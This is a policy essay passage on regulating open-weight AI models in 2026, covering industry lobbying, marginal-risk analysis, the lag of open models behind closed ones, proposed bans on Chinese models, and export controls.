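On 24 July 2026, a group of companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Moonshot had unveiled Kimi K3 a week earlier, and officials in Washington were talking about restricting Chinese models. The letter first carried 25 logos, and OpenAI and Google joined the next day, according to *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, an article by the venture investor Foundation Capital. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed.

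The signatories ask policymakers to do four things:

- give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power
- invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods
- avoid "premature restrictions on open models"
- distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying of closed models

They do not ask for an exemption from testing, and the letter does not mention shutdown duties, certification or liability for modified copies. They also accept that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. Their request closest to safety law is for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". If that means waiting until somebody has been hurt, it conflicts with any rule based on tests before release. But it could mean only that regulators should have evidence, which a worst-case test can provide.

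Most signatories would profit from cheap, widely available models. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips. Amazon, CoreWeave and Together AI rent out computing power or sell access to other companies' models. Uber, Spotify and Zendesk might pay less for AI if more companies offered it. Nonprofits signed too, including Mozilla and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its own models. These interests don't make the arguments wrong. But few of the signatories train models large enough for the frontier laws to cover, so the number of signatures is weak evidence about why developers withhold weights. The letter gives no example of a company that did so because of a safety rule.

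Anthropic did not sign. Three days later it published its own position, in which it denied ever advocating a ban on open weights (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

### Who gains from strict rules

Some critics think closed labs want safety rules in order to hold back competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warns of regulatory capture, where companies turn regulation to their own advantage. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* agrees that closed labs stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open weights. If a rule made it harder to publish a strong free model, customers would have fewer alternatives to paid ones. Brooks adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have both lobbied for licences and export controls on frontier models.

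OpenAI's and Anthropic's behaviour fits the charge only partly. OpenAI publishes weights itself, signed the July letter and opposed SB 1047. In Massachusetts, the two companies endorsed different versions of a safety bill. Anthropic's version required independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months and let the attorney general sue, while OpenAI's did not. Anthropic would also have had to pay for those tests itself. A cynic could reply that it can easily afford them, and that the expense is worthwhile if it hurts rivals more.

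To judge whether a rule is justified, it is more useful to ask whether it burdens open-weight developers without reducing risk than to ask about motives. A duty to shut down strangers' copies would impose such a burden, because no developer can carry it out. An open-weight developer can, however, run six-monthly tests on its own copy and warn people about what it finds. The same question applies to objections from companies that would profit from weaker rules, including many of the letter's signatories.

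### Proposals to encourage publication

The leading labs have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, proposes that any lab using this protection be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models have passed independent risk evaluations. It argues that American open releases are one-off events, so businesses choose Chinese models because they cannot plan around the next American one.

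This would address the lack of reward for publishing without requiring anyone to drop a safety test. The difficulty is deciding which models to publish. The Manhattan Institute wants them to be good enough to beat Chinese alternatives and safe enough to release, without threatening the labs' intellectual property. It concedes that only a narrow range of models would meet all three conditions.

It cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that the best open Chinese models trail the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. An American lab that published each model a year after launch would therefore usually be behind the best open Chinese models, at least in cybersecurity. To compete, it would have to publish within about half a year, when the model might still be earning money and defenders would have had little time to prepare.

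The schedule could also conflict with the evaluations, since tests can overrun, as OpenAI's delay of gpt-oss shows. If the deadline moved every time a result was inconclusive, businesses would lose the predictability they were promised, and a lab that didn't want to publish would have little reason to resolve the doubt. If the deadline stayed fixed, evaluators would be under pressure to approve the model. A lab could also avoid the obligation by not using the antitrust protection, so the exchange only works if labs want that protection badly. Congress would have to limit the protection to security, or competitors might use their meetings to coordinate prices or launch dates.

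The proposal would not specify how much care is enough, or protect a developer from a lawsuit over a modified copy. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner argues that developers should not be indefinitely liable for what unknown third parties build. A cut-off date for liability would make the risk easier to estimate and insure, but anyone injured after that date could not sue the developer and might have nobody else to sue.

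Brooks would permit open models by default, but would accept requiring developers to obtain outside evaluations before release, share the results with government institutes and document their reasons for publishing. He calls these obligations "relatively straightforward". Legislators could make them the conditions of a safe harbour, which would address the uncertainty without rewarding developers that skipped the tests.

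### A comparison that could reveal a chilling effect

To tell whether a safety rule has led developers to withhold weights, a researcher would have to estimate how many models' weights they would have published without it. One method is to compare models above and below a legal threshold, before and after the duties begin. Suppose developers published the weights of 12 out of 40 models above the threshold in the year before a law and 8 out of 40 in the year after, while below the threshold they published 60 out of 120 and then 54 out of 120. The open share fell by 10 percentage points above the threshold and by 5 below it. If both groups would have had the same percentage-point change without the law, the law accounts for the other 5 points, or two models.

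In this invented example, a change of strategy at a single company could produce the whole effect. Real data would be even harder to interpret, because few developers train models near 10^26 FLOP and many do not disclose how much compute they use. Some might deliberately stay just below a threshold, which would be a response to the law but would mix up the two groups. Others might change their plans while a bill was still under debate, so data from the year before the law would already show some of its effect.

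Licences that exclude a region avoid many of these problems. When a company publishes a model everywhere except the EU, the training cost, the test results and the competitors are the same inside and outside the EU, so they cannot explain the exclusion. Researchers could count such exclusions before and after August 2025, when the European duties began, and August 2026, when the Commission could enforce them. They would need to separate the effect of the safety duties from that of data protection rules, for example by checking whether exclusions became more common among text-only models above the threshold. The method would not work for New York's law, because no developer can realistically publish weights to the whole world except one state.

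Researchers could also ask developers about models they decided not to publish. Companies that dislike a rule have a reason to blame it, so internal documents from the time of the decision would be more reliable than later recollections. They would also need each model's safety results. If a rule stopped a company from publishing a model that gave real help with biological weapons, the rule did what legislators intended. Brooks fears the losses from withholding harmless models along with dangerous ones, and researchers cannot distinguish the two by counting releases.

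## Do duties on domestic developers reduce risk if foreign weights stay available?

A duty that stops an American or European company from publishing a dangerous model reduces risk mainly when nobody else has published an equally capable one. In late 2026, the strongest open-weight models were Chinese and trailed the strongest closed models by about half a year. A domestic duty alone could therefore usually delay open access to a capability by months at most, and the benefit of that delay depends on what defenders can do in that time.

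### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is how much more likely a harm is if a developer publishes a model than if it doesn't. The estimate for each case has to account for everything else an attacker could use, such as textbooks, hosted models with weak safeguards, and weights that other companies have already published.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a major AI-assisted attack next year is 1 percent if a company withholds its model. If an equally capable model is already on Hugging Face, publishing might raise the chance to 1.1 percent, because a few attackers would find the new model more convenient. If no such model is available, publishing might raise it to 3 percent. Withholding the weights would prevent 20 times as much risk in the second case as in the first.

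In early 2024, researchers led by Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani argued that studies of open models rarely made this comparison. They wanted researchers to establish what attackers could already do, and how well existing defences worked, before blaming a danger on open weights.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, took a similar approach in a report of 30 July 2024. According to Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* (2024), the NTIA weighed the marginal risk of open models against their benefits and advised the government to collect evidence before regulating them. It did not rule out restricting some models later.

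That advice suited the models of the time, but newer models are more worrying. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Attackers can delete such safeguards from an open-weight model, so they get more help from it than from a hosted model whose safeguards they have to get past. An open release can therefore carry a high marginal risk even when an equally capable hosted model is already on sale.

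The comparison also treats other developers' decisions as fixed. If two companies are each about to publish an equally dangerous model, each can truthfully claim that its own release adds little danger, even though the two releases together create all of it. A domestic duty could stop both if both were American, but only the American one if the other were in Beijing.

Small steps cause a similar problem. If each release is 5 percent more capable than the last, ten releases add up to a 63 percent increase, even though no developer has published anything much more dangerous than what was already available.

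### How far open models trail closed ones

National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* cites two estimates of the gap by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites others by Mozilla and the research group Epoch AI. The table also includes the UK AI Security Institute's estimate for cyber tasks, which the Manhattan Institute cites.

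| Evaluator | Open-weight models | Gap behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models in general | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI, autumn 2026 | GLM 5.3, compared with Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | The best Chinese models, on cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |

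These estimates don't show a trend, because they use different tests and some compare two particular models while others cover a whole class. According to Tom's Hardware, the gap could grow to nine months. In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, the highest of any public model. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, which slightly lowered the standing of Chinese models.

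Kimi K3.1 Pro was also the best open-weight model from any country. Chinese developers no longer led among smaller models, where the American Inkling 2 Mini and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B both scored 20. Chinese models still processed about 61 percent of the text on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in mid-2026. That probably overstates their share of all AI use, because many customers buy directly from the big American labs.

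### How long a duty could delay a capability

If a duty stops an American company from publishing a model, the resulting delay lasts from the day the company would have published it until the day a foreign developer publishes an equally capable one. The table gives both dates as time since the capability first appeared in a closed model.

| When a foreign equivalent becomes downloadable | Delay if the American model would have come out at once | After 3 months | After 6 months |
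|---|---|---|---|
| After 3 months | 3 months | None | None |
| After 6 months | 6 months | 3 months | None |
| After 9 months | 9 months | 6 months | 3 months |

Meta and OpenAI have published models weaker than their best, so the shorter delays are probably more realistic for their releases.

However, the table can understate the delay. A foreign lab could fine-tune or distil an American company's published weights, and so catch up sooner than it would alone. General scores also don't show differences between subjects. For example, Moonshot left cybersecurity data out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, so an American model trained on that data might be further ahead in hacking than in general ability.

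Requiring a test is easier to justify than requiring a company to withhold its model, because a test is useful even when withholding the model would delay attackers only briefly. A test can show whether the model offers attackers anything they cannot already download. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with Chinese open-weight models for this reason. If the comparison shows that a model adds nothing, the developer has a good argument for publishing it.

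### The proposal to ban Chinese weights

Domestic duties don't affect models that foreign developers have already published. The US government could try to stop Americans from using those models, and it considered doing so after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a day, the model had overtaken Fable 5 on a well-known coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

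Four days after the launch, Axios reported that officials were considering ways to discourage the use of Chinese models without an outright ban, including procurement restrictions and cybersecurity warnings (*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI*, 2026). The year before, the Commerce Department had examined putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would effectively have blocked American access to their technology without a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on labs that had stolen American technology through distillation.

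On 22 July Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies signed a letter warning that a ban would raise their costs while foreign competitors kept access to the models. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* reports that the letter cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. The survey covered Y Combinator's network, so it is weak evidence about American business in general, but a ban would still raise costs for the companies that use these models.

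The Atlantic Council also asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved. The coding company Cursor has already done this, building its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. A ban would need a rule for when a modified copy becomes a new model, and a threshold based on the amount of computing could let people evade the ban or catch heavily modified American products.

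Amodei doubts that a ban would reach malicious users, and he also worries that an authoritarian government could build more powerful models than the United States has. In his July post for Anthropic, he argues that publishing weights is irrelevant to that danger, because the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for China's military. He concedes that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. That would benefit Anthropic, which makes his opposition to a ban more credible, but the limits on chips and distillation that he prefers would help Anthropic too.

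A ban might still protect American companies from flaws in the models they use. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, argues that Chinese models carry risks even when American companies run them on their own machines. But protecting those companies is a different purpose from stopping attackers, and testing each model would serve it better than a rule based on nationality.

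As of the latest reports, the US government had not banned Chinese open-weight models. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026) reports that in mid-October no Chinese open-weight developer was on the Entity List over distillation. On 18 November Reuters found that officials had still not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Officials were discussing whether to require companies such as Airbnb, which uses Qwen in customer service, to disclose on their websites that they used Chinese models.

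### Where export controls still work

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models after publication, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. The published file is not a promising chokepoint, because it is usually exempt from the controls and copies are already abroad.

The abandoned January 2025 rule on model weights reflected this limit. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm King & Spalding. It also put marginal-risk reasoning into law by exempting closed models less powerful than the best open ones. A foreign lab could therefore free a closed American model from the controls by publishing the weights of a more powerful one.

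Governments have more control over what a developer needs for its next model, especially chips. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators that already do this need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. The data centres must also identify their end users, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

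The rule could cause long delays. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* quotes unnamed people familiar with two Chinese labs:

- Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026. The new restrictions could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later.
- Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. If it lost all its overseas computing, the interval could grow to a year or more, and Kimi K4 might not arrive until mid-2027.

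The dates are uncertain because the sources are anonymous and these labs have an interest in how Washington sees the rule. Z.AI has also found a partial way around the problem. It released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model, in November and claims that a new design lets it match models three or four times as large.

Limiting access to American models could also slow foreign developers who use distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic has linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation campaigns, and one of the unnamed sources attributes part of GLM-5.5's delay to better safeguards against distillation. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, told VOA that blocking distillation would slow updates to existing models sooner, while restricting computing power would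 do more to slow the large training runs behind new flagship models.

These measures would not withdraw models people have already downloaded, but they could make a domestic duty more useful. If foreign open-weight models were nine months behind instead of six, stopping a dangerous American release would delay the capability by up to three more months.

The effect of export controls may not last. Chan expects the gap to widen at first, but thinks that switching to Chinese chips could eventually make China's AI industry less vulnerable to them. An article in Just Security similarly says that the controls may gain time but probably can't determine who leads in AI.

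### China's own export controls

The Chinese government might also make Chinese weights harder to get. President Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a speech the day after Kimi K3's launch. But that same month, Chinese regulators were reportedly talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.AI's other name) about limits on exporting model weights, according to Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*.

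On 16 October the Chinese government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export-control list. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* lists three thresholds: training with 10^26 FLOP, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a ranking among the world's top ten models. Press accounts differ on whether these thresholds apply only to models trained on "important data", a term that Chinese regulators define broadly. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the size threshold.

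The draft restricts open models less than closed ones. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that it excludes open-source technology already in the public domain and would allow simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports involving open-source AI. But a new flagship model is not in the public domain until its developer publishes it, so the government could still refuse a licence for its first release.

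The consultation ended on 15 November, but a temporary duty to register exports of the listed technologies has applied since the day of the announcement. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds no precedent for this and suggests that Beijing wants better data before deciding what to license. The duty evidently has not ended open releases, since Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is not cutting off its models now but is making clear that it can.

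China's Commerce Ministry justified the draft partly by the risk that malicious groups would use the technology to attack critical infrastructure. American legislators have given similar reasons for their safety bills. Amodei thinks that testing would have to be global to work, and that China might cooperate on biological weapons because they endanger it too. The ministry's explanation gives that hope some support, though export controls also give Beijing commercial and political leverage.

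If China did stop publishing its largest models, the case for domestic duties would be stronger. American and European companies would more often be the first to publish a model with a given capability, and attackers would have fewer substitutes for any model those companies withheld.

### Do attackers gain more than defenders?

Open weights helped a defender when Hugging Face used GLM 5.2 to investigate the July break-in. A hosted model with an exception for vetted security teams might have worked too, but Hugging Face would have had to find a willing provider during an emergency and send it sensitive evidence.

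The case is weaker evidence for publishing the next model, because defenders can already use GLM 5.2. The benefits of a new model, like its risks, need to be compared with those of models already available. Withholding a model that is no more capable than these would have little effect on attackers or defenders, but publishing one that is much better at finding software flaws could help both a great deal.

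In their July letter, the technology companies presented openness as a possible route to safety. Amodei's counterexample is biology, where he expects defences to take much longer than attacks. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines. Vaccines were authorised within a year, but producing and distributing enough of them took much longer.

Cybersecurity is more balanced, because attackers and defenders look for the same flaws, and a defender who finds one first can fix it. The outcome then depends on how quickly people install the fix. Waiting even a few months before publishing the weights would give software companies time to use a hosted version of the model to find and fix many of the worst flaws.

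A few months would do much less to prepare for an unknown virus, but they would still shorten the time during which an attack was possible. In the earlier example, publishing a model with no equivalent raised the yearly risk by 2 percentage points, so a six-month delay would avoid about 1 point. The danger would return once a foreign developer published an equal model, though that developer might also test its model and decide not to publish it. The biological risk is therefore a strong reason to be careful about a release, but one country's duty can do little to reduce it unless other countries act too.

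### Could restrictions make people less safe?

Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative may move risks instead of reducing them. Employees may turn to unapproved tools, and customers may switch to providers not subject to Western rules. Countries without the chips to train their own models would become more dependent on foreign cloud companies. Gomes cites research showing that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those countries offer the specialised chips used for AI.

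The evidence that people evade restrictions is suggestive but not very relevant. In a 2025 Gartner survey that Gomes cites, 69 percent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This shows that people break workplace rules when a tool is useful, but not that keeping a dangerous model unpublished leads to more attacks.

Z.AI published GLM-5.2 the day after the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and promoted it as a model that any company could download and run, according to Lawfare. The order cannot have caused the release, which must have taken months to prepare, but it gave foreign customers a good reason to want a model that the US government could not switch off.

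Export controls on open models would also do little to prevent misuse at home, as another Just Security article points out, and checking who downloads a model would destroy much of its openness. These objections are convincing against broad bans and unpredictable orders, but less so against a test before release, which leaves most models available and gives customers no reason to look elsewhere.

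The reply to Gomes is that users can only switch to a model that exists. If an American company wants to publish a model that is no better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, blocking the release would mostly send users to Kimi. But if the model would be the first that could reliably guide a novice through making a pathogen, blocking it would leave anyone who wanted that help with nowhere else to get it until another developer caught up.

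*Responsibility follows control*, an essay that generally favours placing duties on whoever controls each decision, calls irreversibility the strongest argument for restricting an open release. It would still allow a release to be blocked only on extraordinary evidence, and only when safeguards in products and rules on their use could not prevent a serious danger in time. That standard makes sense for a model similar to ones already openly available, since publishing it by mistake adds little risk. It is too demanding for a first release, because wrongly blocking a harmless model delays access by some months, but a dangerous model cannot be withdrawn once its weights are published.

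A law could therefore require more evidence of safety when no comparable weights are public, and less once they are. Regulators would need up-to-date comparisons of specific dangerous abilities, because models with similar overall scores could still differ in one that matters. They would also have to repeat the comparison while a developer waited to publish, since comparable weights could become public within months.
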